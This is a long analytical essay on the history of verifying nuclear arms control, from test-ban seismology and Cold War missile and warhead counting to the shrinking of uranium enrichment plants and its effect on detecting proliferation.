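In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, with about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold on condition that both sides also stopped smaller tests for a time, but it did not accept the inspection quota. American experts thought that magnitude 4.75 corresponded to a yield of about 20 kilotons. By a later formula for Kazakhstan, the threshold would have limited tests at the future main Soviet site there to 2.5 kilotons.

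Better data then reduced the number of inspections that seemed necessary. By August 1962, American researchers expected only 10 to 15 unexplained events above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union each year. The United States lowered its request to between eight and ten inspections. Daley writes that by early 1963 it was asking for seven, while Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three.

Suppose there are twelve unexplained events in a year, inspectors choose among them at random, and a visit to a real test site always finds the evidence. If one event is a hidden test, three inspections have a 25 per cent chance of finding it and seven have a 58 per cent chance. If four are hidden tests, the chances of finding at least one are 75 and 99 per cent. Three inspections would therefore have been a serious deterrent to a series of tests but a weak one to a single test. Which case mattered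 depended on what a state could gain from one test, which seismologists could not determine from their data.

In 1961 a panel of scientists advised the new American administration that its positions on this problem should not be "controlled by the technical issues", according to *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*. A treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and support for a comprehensive ban would have been too weak even if the two governments had agreed on a number of inspections. The Soviet Union also saw inspections as a cover for espionage. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, without a halt to underground tests. In Moscow, President Kennedy's envoy tried once more for a complete ban and then settled for the partial one.

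The Limited Test Ban Treaty had no verification provisions because both governments assumed that their own instruments would be enough to monitor compliance. The American military chiefs asked for an extensive programme of underground testing in return for supporting the treaty. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

### What the opponents got right

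Opponents of a complete ban had better arguments in 1963 than Romney's mistaken estimates suggest. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device called Gnome in New Mexico at a depth of about 350 metres. Seismologists using the normal methods estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, which would have led them to classify it as an earthquake. The Soviet Union's proposed inspection rules would also have left the site outside the area open to inspectors.

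Small tests could also matter militarily. A panel led by Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, estimated in 1962 that the proposed system would miss explosions below 1.5 to 20 kilotons, depending on the ground. Nitze thought the Soviet Union could use undetected tests to study most of the important principles of weapon design, including those of neutron weapons.

The opponents could also point to the pause in testing that both superpowers had begun in late 1958 without agreed controls. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with a large series that it had plainly been preparing for some time, and an American panel concluded that much of the research was done during the pause. The American laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case it looked like preparation. Seismometers cannot detect design work or preparations, so even a perfect network would not have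 given a warning.

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, and that the Geneva network, which was never built, would have done about ten times better. Their argument is persuasive about the seismology, but it relies on hindsight. The method of comparing surface waves with P-waves was barely known when the treaty was signed, and much of the later progress came from studying the underground tests that the treaty allowed.

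### The 150-kiloton dispute

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, raised the American proposal from 100 because the secretary of defence would accept nothing lower. According to van der Vink and Paine, stations outside the Soviet Union could easily have monitored a limit of 75 or 100 kilotons, so the higher limit probably served the American weapons programme.

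An explosion of that size is unmistakable, and the argument was over its exact yield. American estimates were accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Estimates for Soviet tests also had to be corrected for the different geology of the test sites. In 1977 a scientific panel advising the US Air Force agreed that a correction was needed but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests.

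Under the formulas above, a legal 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.08. The Nevada formula converts this to roughly 470 kilotons without a correction and about 265 with half the correction. The formula that the US government used is secret, so these figures indicate only how much the choice of correction could matter. Through most of the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

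A cautious correction is reasonable if missing a violation is worse than making a false accusation. By then, Soviet missile warheads had yields of around 500 kilotons, and Pentagon officials argued that secret tests at 300 to 450 kilotons would be militarily valuable. But they also told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300, without explaining how unlikely that was. A 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less and the same chance of measuring 600 or more, and a country that cheated could not choose the direction of the error.

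President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an American method called CORRTEX, in which a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb measures how fast the shock wave spreads. In a joint experiment in 1988, Soviet scientists watched the Americans use it on a test in Nevada. The cables gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, which appeared to put the American test over the legal limit, while the Soviet news agency reported a yield of 140 from distant Soviet seismometers. American officials insisted that the test was within the limit. Given the 30 per cent uncertainty claimed for CORRTEX, all these readings are compatible with a legal test.

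CORRTEX also could not detect hidden tests, because monitors have to know in advance where the bomb will be. Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who opposed a complete ban promoted it for that reason. They were campaigners as well as analysts, and Paine's organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had helped set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site in 1986. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also found in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX. The Senate approved the 1974 treaty in 1990, after the two governments had negotiated new verification rules.

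### Adequacy as a political settlement

Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that deciding how to judge compliance is a political problem in its own right, because states have no authority above them to do the judging. Disputes over verification are therefore not simply a by-product of other disagreements. In her account, states agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want a treaty and believe that workable monitoring will not burden them too much. Players who do not want limits can make the real difficulties worse by raising their demands.

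Technical evidence still matters in this account. As Daley summarises her argument, instruments have detection limits and false alarm rates can be measured, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

The test-ban record supports Gallagher on several points. The Nixon and Ford administrations regarded factor-of-two accuracy as adequate, but the Reagan administration called similar accuracy unacceptable. She notes that Reagan's government eventually said a complete ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified. Her theory is harder to test where leaders wanted a treaty and still failed, as Eisenhower and Kennedy did, because one can always find some important player who did not want it. Sensors also had more influence in some areas than her emphasis on politics might suggest. States banned atmospheric tests in 1963 partly because those tests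 were easy to detect, and better earthquake counts helped lower the American demand for inspections from 20 to seven.

### A global network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, although the United States has observed a moratorium on testing since 1992 (Congressional Research Service, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*). By September 2026 the treaty had 179 parties (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

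The treaty's monitoring network is nonetheless almost complete, with 307 of 337 planned facilities certified by February 2026. It includes seismometers, instruments that detect sound waves in the air and sea, and instruments that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. It detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, the only declared tests of this century. This is good evidence that the network would detect a new nuclear power's test if the country did not try to hide it. It is little evidence that the network would detect a muffled test, because North Korea announced its explosions and had no reason to hide them.

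The CTBTO has made different claims about what its network can detect. In October 2025 Robert Floyd said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion" (Floyd 2025, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). In February 2026 he put its detection limit at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty also bans smaller explosions, so opponents can still argue that it would bind states that comply while others tested below the limit.

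### The events of 22 June 2020

In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. On 6 February 2026 the US government specifically accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, later said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away at Lop Nur, China's test site. WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* reports that he saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". China called the accusation "completely groundless".

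Floyd first replied, in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later he added that it had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the size the network can identify, and nobody could determine their cause with confidence from these data alone. An outside expert quoted by NPR (2026) also saw no strong conclusive evidence for a test and said the data could neither confirm nor rule one out.

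The reports concerned possible tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes. If the formulas for Kazakhstan and Nevada held for such small events, which is doubtful, a magnitude of 2.75 would correspond to about 5 tonnes in Kazakhstan or 36 in Nevada. A test of several hundred tonnes would therefore have needed substantial muffling to produce so small a signal. The United States is still working on how to recognise muffled tests, and *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports an experiment with ordinary explosives meant to help.

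Inspectors on the ground might settle such a dispute, though evidence from 2020 could have faded. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries were rehearsing an inspection in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026). Inspectors cannot use the treaty to inspect Lop Nur until the treaty enters into force, which requires China and the United States to ratify it.

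## Counting missiles and warheads in the Cold War

Unlike seismologists, who agreed on what they were trying to detect, negotiators who wanted to limit nuclear missiles first had to decide what to count: missiles, launchers, warheads, explosive power or the weight a missile could lift. The choice affected which country seemed to be ahead and how much access each needed to check the other's count.

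The United States and the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons, so this case concerns limits between nuclear powers rather than proliferation. The case is relevant because Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that monitoring depends partly on how states think technology turns into power, and the two superpowers left a rich record of such beliefs. Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the period to argue that major powers do not accept verified limits on weapons that matter to them.

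### Satellites and silos

In the 1950s American officials feared first a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", and the United States built a very large force in response. Its reconnaissance satellites began returning film in August 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to between 10 and 25.

ICBM silos are easy to photograph from space because each one takes many months and a lot of concrete to build and cannot be moved afterwards. Missiles and warheads are harder to see, since a missile can be stored in a warehouse and its warheads are hidden under a nose cone.

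The first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, followed from this in May 1972. One froze the number of launchers (silos and submarine tubes) for five years. It did not limit spare missiles, warheads or bombers. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them, and neither admitted inspectors. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor by itself.

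Negotiators had reasons besides visibility for choosing launchers. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter of a biography of Paul Nitze, describes President Nixon and Henry Kissinger as wanting a deal as part of their policy of détente. Nitze, who represented the Pentagon at the talks, had different aims. The freeze left the Soviet Union with roughly 1,600 ICBM launchers to America's 1,054, which the United States could accept because it was ahead in bombers and in a technology that the agreement did not cover.

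### Three ways to outgrow the launcher

The multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV) lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. Between 1970 and 1975 the United States replaced single-warhead missiles in 550 silos with missiles that carried three, adding 1,100 warheads without adding a launcher. The Soviet Union followed with the SS-18, which could carry ten warheads.

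A satellite cannot count the warheads inside a missile, but radars and listening posts can observe a flight test. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, therefore counted missiles by type. If a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. Because the rule relied on tests rather than the contents of each silo, it made test data more important. The treaty banned encrypting signals from test missiles where this would impede verification, and the two governments then argued about what the ban covered.

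Mobile missiles also made the count less reliable. The Soviet SS-20, which entered service in 1976 and could reach western Europe, travelled on a lorry. If photographs showed a launcher in each of two forests, an analyst could not be sure whether there were two launchers or one that had moved. To count such missiles reliably, monitors had to watch the factory, or the other side had to keep its missiles in known places and display them on request.

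Cruise missiles were even harder to count. They are small pilotless aircraft launched from ships, bombers or lorries, and a nuclear one can look the same as a conventional one. SALT II counted the bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles. There was no comparable sign that a ship carried them, and the later START I treaty left sea-launched cruise missiles to separate political declarations.

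### What leaders thought they were comparing

Statistical research on whether nuclear superiority helps a state in a crisis compared warhead counts, assuming that warheads are the right measure and that governments know the numbers. To correct this, Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, repeated two prominent studies with new data and found that their results depended on how he measured the nuclear balance.

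He then turned to archives and interviews from the United States and the Soviet Union. He found that states used several numerical and non-numerical measures, and often had wrong or incomplete information about the size, make-up and configuration of other arsenals. He calls the ways leaders understood and responded to the balance "inconsistent, asymmetric, and subjective".

In the SALT talks, Soviet negotiators wanted to count any weapon that could strike the other side's homeland, including American aircraft in Europe. American negotiators wanted to count only weapons of intercontinental range, which left those aircraft out. Both definitions were reasonable, and each made the side that proposed it look weaker.

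American judgements were also inconsistent over time. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Pavel Podvig notes that the United States kept its lead in total strategic warheads while it grew more worried about Soviet ICBMs. Some intelligence projections for the mid-1980s were as high as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads, more than twice the actual number.

Soviet beliefs are harder to establish. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995) compares American Cold War assessments with later accounts by former Soviet officials. Related interviews appear in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. In one, a general recalled an exercise that assumed 80 million Soviet dead, in which the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, trembled when he had to press a button and asked his defence minister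 whether this was definitely an exercise. The interviews suggest that Soviet leaders dreaded nuclear war even while they supported preparations to fight one. But the officials were speaking after their side had lost, and may have wished to look prudent.

Logan's evidence supports the view that power depends partly on who is judging it. But the evidence is about how people judge arsenals, and Emery-Xu and colleagues, not Logan, extend the idea to monitoring. Supporting that extension requires a case in which a belief changed what a government asked to see.

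### Throw-weight

Throw-weight is the load that a missile can send towards its targets, including the warheads and the stage that releases them. The Soviet SS-18 had a throw-weight of about 8,800 kilograms, roughly eight times that of the American Minuteman III. Some American analysts thought throw-weight was the real measure of the nuclear balance, because a country with spare lifting power could later add warheads to its missiles.

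The fear arose because the Soviet Union needed about 2,100 warheads to aim two at each of the 1,054 American silos, and 308 SS-18s with ten warheads each would carry 3,080. According to Podvig, one argument in the mid-1970s was that the Soviet Union would have more throw-weight left than the United States after an exchange of strikes. Nitze was among the most prominent people to worry. *The Nitze Scenario*, from the same biography, reports that he found the Soviet build-up ambiguous because Moscow might be aiming at parity, or at superiority in launchers and throw-weight.

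This belief led at once to demands, and in SALT I the United States obtained a rule against converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, with any increase in a silo's dimensions limited to 10 to 15 per cent. Satellites could check silo dimensions, but these were a poor proxy for throw-weight. The Soviet Union soon fitted the SS-19, which could lift several times as much as its predecessor, into modified silos that stayed within the limit.

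The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, START I, capped each side's total throw-weight at 3,600 tonnes, a little over half the Soviet level, and halved the number of Soviet heavy missiles to 154. Monitors need the measurements that a missile transmits in flight to calculate its throw-weight, so the treaty banned most encryption of these signals and required each side to hand over recordings of its tests. American officials would have had much less reason to ask for the recordings if they had cared only about the number of launchers.

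Podvig's Soviet documents indicate that the underlying fear was mistaken. American intelligence had overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and an inaccurate missile is unlikely to destroy a hardened silo, however large its payload. Even so, the fear led to the demand for throw-weight limits.

American demands to limit throw-weight, the payload a missile can carry, may not have come entirely from sincere fear of Soviet missiles. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, John Maurer distinguishes three aims of arms control: disarmament, stability and military advantage. Large land-based missiles, which the Soviet Union was best at building, are bad for stability because they threaten other missiles and are themselves good targets. An American official who wanted either stability or an advantage could therefore ask for limits on throw-weight, and the same records might fit either motive. Coe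 and Vaynman add that a belief in superiority should not by itself prevent a deal, because even a state that wants to be ahead would rather spend less to get there. Beliefs may therefore explain what the two sides counted better than whether they reached an agreement.

### From "adequate" to "effective"

The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations asked for "adequate" verification. They wanted to detect cheating large enough to affect the military balance, and to detect it early enough to respond. The Reagan administration said this was too lenient and demanded "effective" verification, which in the administration's first years meant much more access to Soviet territory.

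The wording of the standard changed more than its meaning. In 1988, Nitze told the Senate that "effective" verification meant being able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, could have accepted that definition. In terms of the illustration above, both standards required a high enough D. The Reagan administration estimated a higher q, the chance that the Soviet Union would cheat, and also faced mobile missiles that satellites could not count well.

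The demand for access peaked in the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), which covered the SS-20 and the American missiles that arrived in Europe from 1983. In March 1987 the United States proposed a right to inspect suspicious sites almost anywhere, at short notice. The Soviet Union had refused intrusive inspection for decades, but under Mikhail Gorbachev it began to say it might accept if its own inspectors could enter American bases and private factories. American intelligence agencies, military services and arms manufacturers then considered what it would mean to be inspected themselves. In August the United States narrowed its proposal to inspections of listed sites.

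The argument within the government continued. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* describes a meeting in a Miami hotel on 10 September 1987, where the level of verification was first on the list that officials brought to Reagan. They disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate.

American officials had a good reason for asking for less access. In July Gorbachev had agreed to give up all such missiles worldwide, whereas an earlier plan would have left each side 100 warheads. Under a total ban, any missile that a monitor sees is a violation. But officials also worried about what inspections would expose on the American side. In February 1988 George Shultz, the secretary of state, told colleagues planning the strategic treaty that they would have to weigh the intrusiveness of inspections against the effect on America's own security. This is the trade-off between transparency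 and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Shultz's remark also suggests that some of the earlier demand for access had been easy to make because nobody expected Moscow to agree.

Vaynman, whose data cover about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, argues that uncertainty helped bring about the treaty. A state will not sign if it is sure its rival will cheat, and it may not need a formal treaty if it is sure its rival will show restraint. When political upheaval makes a hostile rival less predictable, a deal with strong monitoring becomes worth the risk. In the illustration, with B at 5 and L at 200, a fall in q from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the tolerable chance of missing a violation from 2.8 to 5 per cent. That standard is still strict, which fits her prediction of intrusive inspections. The INF case also fits, although Gorbachev's willingness to make concessions could explain much of the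 outcome without American uncertainty.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991. They exchanged lists of their missiles and sites. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the missiles being destroyed, and returned at short notice for 13 years.

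The most unusual provisions concerned mobile missiles. The first stage of the banned SS-20 looked much like that of the permitted SS-25, so up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk and examined what came out. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Up to six times a year, the United States could also ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of SS-25 garages at a base within six hours and display the missiles. This let the United States see the missiles by satellite without sending inspectors onto the base.

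START I extended these methods to long-range weapons and added warhead inspections. It counted each missile as carrying a set number of warheads, based on its type. Inspectors chose a missile, the host removed its nose cone, and the inspectors counted the objects underneath, which the host could cover to hide their design. New START, which took effect in 2011, counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile.

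| Agreement | What it counted | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Silos and submarine tubes | Warheads, spare missiles, bombers |
| SALT II, 1979 | Launchers and bombers, with lower limits for those with multiple warheads | Actual number of warheads on each missile |
| INF, 1987 | Every ground-launched missile in the banned range | Missiles of similar range at sea or on aircraft |
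| START I, 1991 | Warheads assigned to each type, and throw-weight | Warheads in storage |
| New START, 2010 | Warheads on each deployed missile, and one per bomber | Warheads in storage, most bomber weapons |

Checking a sample deters large-scale cheating better than small-scale cheating. Suppose a country has 400 deployed missiles and inspectors open ten at random each year. If it has secretly put an extra warhead on 40 of them, the inspectors have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it has done so on five, the chance is about 12 per cent. Five extra warheads would not matter much to a country that already faced 1,550, so a modest D was enough.

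### Is there really no precedent?

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, there is no clear historical case of major powers holding back a powerful weapon technology for which they had no substitute. They also say that major powers have been unwilling to allow invasive monitoring.

They argue that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the other product of SALT I, limited a technology that did not work well enough to change the balance, and that the United States withdrew once missile defence began to look viable. The withdrawal took effect in 2002. This argument relies partly on hindsight. In the late 1960s, American planners took Soviet missile defences seriously enough to develop MIRVs to overwhelm them. If beliefs about power determine what states will accept, then what states believed in 1972 should count for more than what engineers later learned.

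Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe the treaty as a limit on deployment, which it was, but it also banned the development and testing of sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based defences. The chief American negotiator told the Senate that the ban began at field testing, because neither side could monitor laboratory work. The treaty is therefore a partial precedent for limiting development, covering only the stages that satellites could observe. Both powers kept enough offensive missiles to deter an attack, so the treaty does not refute the point about substitutes.

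The INF Treaty does not refute the claim about substitutes either. Maurer stresses that the treaty was narrow, binding two countries and only their land-based missiles in one band of ranges. Each side could still hit the same targets from submarines, aircraft or silos. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the strategic treaties in a similar way, arguing that an extra warhead is worth little once a country can retaliate after any attack. These cases are consistent with the claim, but partly because "substitute" is such a loose term that a country with thousands of nuclear weapons has one for nearly anything.

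The article's claim about invasive monitoring is weaker. Under the INF Treaty, foreign inspectors lived outside American and Soviet missile plants for years. The article lists the treaty's inspections in an appendix but does not discuss them in its argument. The appendix also lists START I and New START as relying on national technical means alone, although both provided for on-site inspections. The superpowers did refuse to grant each other a right to search anywhere.

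That refusal had a downside. In 2019 the United States left the INF Treaty over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. According to American officials, Russia had tested it to a forbidden range from a fixed launcher and to a shorter range from a mobile one, which made it look like a permitted weapon. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and visits to old SS-20 sites probably would not have found a new missile anyway. American intelligence found it but took years to establish what it was.

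### The end of New START

New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads (*United States nuclear weapons 2022*, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2022). It allowed 18 inspections a year. The two countries also exchanged data every six months, notified each other when weapons moved, and shared recordings of some flight tests.

The notices helped each side interpret the totals. In the year to September 2021, the American count fell by 10 launchers and rose by 69 warheads, although the arsenal had not really changed. The survey attributes these changes to launchers moving in and out of maintenance. Without the notices, a suspicious rival might have mistaken the 69 additional warheads for the start of a build-up.

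The totals also depended on counting rules. Schneider (2023) reports that Russia declared 1,549 warheads on 1 September 2022, one below the limit, under a rule that counted each heavy bomber as one warhead. He objects that this total did not reflect the greater capacity of Russia's modernised bombers. The objection has merit, since a bomber can carry a dozen or more cruise missiles, but the rule applied equally to American bombers.

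Most monitoring under New START had stopped before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own. When the treaty expired, the legal limits ended, along with the right to restart inspections and the ban on hiding weapons from satellites.

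On 12 May 2026 Russia announced a successful test of the Sarmat, the long-delayed replacement for the SS-18. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) calls it the missile's first known successful flight since April 2022. American satellites can still count the silos, but under New START Russia would also have had to show the new missile to American inspectors and declare how many warheads each deployed missile carried.

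## Uranium enrichment: from giant plants to small ones

The first uranium enrichment plants were far larger than the missile silos that American satellites could count. Today a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit inside an ordinary building. Enrichment is therefore the clearest nuclear example of a technical change that helps states hide proliferation.

### What enrichment does

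Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to about 5 per cent for a typical power reactor and about 90 per cent for a typical bomb. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so a plant has to use tiny physical differences to separate them and repeat the process many times.

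Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). A SWU is expressed in kilograms, but it measures neither the weight of the uranium nor the energy used. As Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, explain, the number depends on how much uranium goes in and comes out and on how enriched each stream is. If F kilograms of feed yield P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, then

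SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. By this formula, a kilogram of 5 per cent reactor fuel takes about 7 SWU if the waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. The figure is the same for any enrichment method, so it allows a fair comparison between plants of different kinds.

Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016) calculate in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* that producing one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU) and 8 tonnes of natural uranium. Producing it from ordinary reactor fuel, already enriched to 5 per cent, takes only about 1,200 SWU, so a state that has made such fuel has already done roughly three-quarters of the enrichment work.

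### Three generations of plant

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) gives the best-known account of how enrichment plants shrank. Scott Kemp teaches nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and once advised the US State Department on non-proliferation. His opening passage, reproduced in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), describes the gaseous-diffusion plant that the United States built at Oak Ridge during the Second World War. The plant employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak and covered 44 acres under one roof. By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office, describes the main building as 54 connected four-storey blocks forming a U almost half a mile long.

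Kemp writes that by the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. He estimated that such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

Lasers may offer a third generation of enrichment technology. *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology* (Snyder, 2016) models a plant that uses laser light to help separate the isotopes. According to *SILEX laser uranium enrichment technology may create new nuclear-proliferation risks* (Laser Focus World, 2016), a 15-by-20-metre room would be enough to make 32.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year.

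| | Gaseous diffusion | Centrifuge | Laser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant described | Oak Ridge, 1945 | Plant for one bomb a year | Plant for one bomb a year |
| Space | 44 acres (about 178,000 square metres) | A school cafeteria | 300 square metres |
| Power | Nearly three times Detroit's use | One diesel generator | Less than almost all centrifuge designs of 2016 |
| Basis | A plant that ran | Designs that several countries have built | A physicist's model |

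The first column isn't directly comparable with the others, because Oak Ridge served a wartime programme that wanted as much uranium as possible. The power needed for a single bomb's worth gives a fairer comparison. Diffusion takes between 2,300 and 3,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU, according to SIPRI's *Enrichment processes*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. For modern centrifuges a commonly quoted round figure is 50. If a plant spreads 5,000 SWU over a year of 8,760 hours, its average load is

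Diffusion: 5,000 × 2,400 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 1,400 kilowatts, or 1.4 megawatts

Centrifuge: 5,000 × 50 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 30 kilowatts

Older centrifuges use more power than this, but even at twice the rate the load would be under 60 kilowatts.

Diffusion plants were so conspicuous because the method worked well only at enormous scale. Power per bomb does not by itself explain it, since 1.4 megawatts is an ordinary load for a factory. Each pass separates so little that uranium for a bomb has to go through thousands of stages, and the state would have to manufacture special equipment for every stage. SIPRI estimates that a plant would need at least a year to build up to that level of enrichment. Commercial plants were even larger because they served many reactors. By the same arithmetic, the French plant at Tricastin, with a capacity of 10.8 million SWU a year, would have drawn about 3,000 megawatts at full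 output.

SIPRI adds that every country that tried to build a diffusion plant succeeded, even though governments kept the key components secret. It concludes that capital cost and industrial effort probably limited the technology's spread more than secrecy did. If so, the centrifuge removed the more important barrier.

Switching to centrifuges also made enrichment plants much harder to detect from a distance. A diffusion plant gives off about 10,000 watts of heat per square metre, which a satellite with an infrared camera can detect. Wood and colleagues estimate about 160 for a typical centrifuge plant, similar to a restaurant or canteen, and conclude that infrared imaging cannot find it. The plant can also look like any other industrial building. Very little gas leaks out, because the pipes run below atmospheric pressure, and nobody can detect the leaks from more than a few kilometres away.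 Air sampling can therefore help confirm a suspicion about a known site, but it is not a practical way to search a whole country.

Moving from centrifuges to lasers would shrink plants much less than the previous change in technology did. At 160 watts per square metre, a load of 30 kilowatts corresponds to a little under 200 square metres of floor, which is no larger than Snyder's room. This estimate is rough, but slides from the US National Academies also say only that lasers need less space than "most centrifuge designs", with a question mark beside Urenco, the European company that makes some of the most advanced centrifuges.

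### The case against relying on supply controls

Governments have tried to slow the spread of centrifuges mainly through supply controls, under which exporting states license or refuse sales of parts, special materials and machine tools. Kemp argues that these controls are no longer enough, because nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that exporters could usefully control. He supports this with the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and with formerly secret studies by the American and British governments.

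Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that, by Kemp's count, 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Many or most developing countries could now muster those resources, because bomb technology has stood still while ordinary industry has improved. In the MIT News interview *3 Questions*, Kemp said that technology had once been a real barrier but slowly ceased to be one in the 1970s and 1980s.

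Since he also thinks that outsiders would struggle to detect a secret plant, he concludes that governments should work on the reasons states want bombs. They could reduce the threats that make a state feel it needs one, and build a stigma against nuclear weapons like the one against chemical weapons. On this view, the number of nuclear powers depends more on governments' motives than on their technical ability. He points out that most countries able to build centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, did not go on to build a bomb.

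Efforts to restrict a technology can also make governments want it more. Wood and colleagues describe how the dispute over Iran turned the centrifuge into a symbol of power in the Middle East, although many civilian technologies are more impressive to build. The governments of Pakistan and Iran used that symbolism to win support at home. Several Gulf states announced an interest in nuclear power shortly after Iran's programme became popular, and Wood and colleagues suspect the two were connected. Emery-Xu and colleagues claim that beliefs about power affect monitoring. Such beliefs can lead a fearful monitor to demand more access, and in this case they also gave more states a reason to own the machines that monitors would then have to watch.

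### What has slowed centrifuge programmes

Kemp's evidence is stronger on whether a competent industrial state can build a centrifuge than on whether a poor or badly run one can do so quickly and in secret. Italy and Sweden had advanced engineering industries, while the governments that have caused the most alarm had outside help. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan copied centrifuge designs while working for Urenco in the Netherlands, and Pakistan used them to build the plant that supplied the uranium for its first bomb. Khan later sold old parts and drawings to Iran and Libya. Iraq turned down his offer because it feared a trap, but it relied on disaffected German engineers.

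Some of what these states bought was tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. The American physicist Jesse Beams separated isotopes of chlorine with a centrifuge in 1934, but the wartime bomb project could not make the method work reliably for uranium. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, helped to solve the problem in the Soviet Union. After his release in 1956, American intelligence agents found him and eventually persuaded him to repeat the work in Virginia, and new American and European machines followed. The United States already had a large nuclear industry, yet it still gained a great deal from one experienced man. Because he could bring what he knew across the Iron Curtain simply by travelling, his case also shows how easily tacit knowledge can move.

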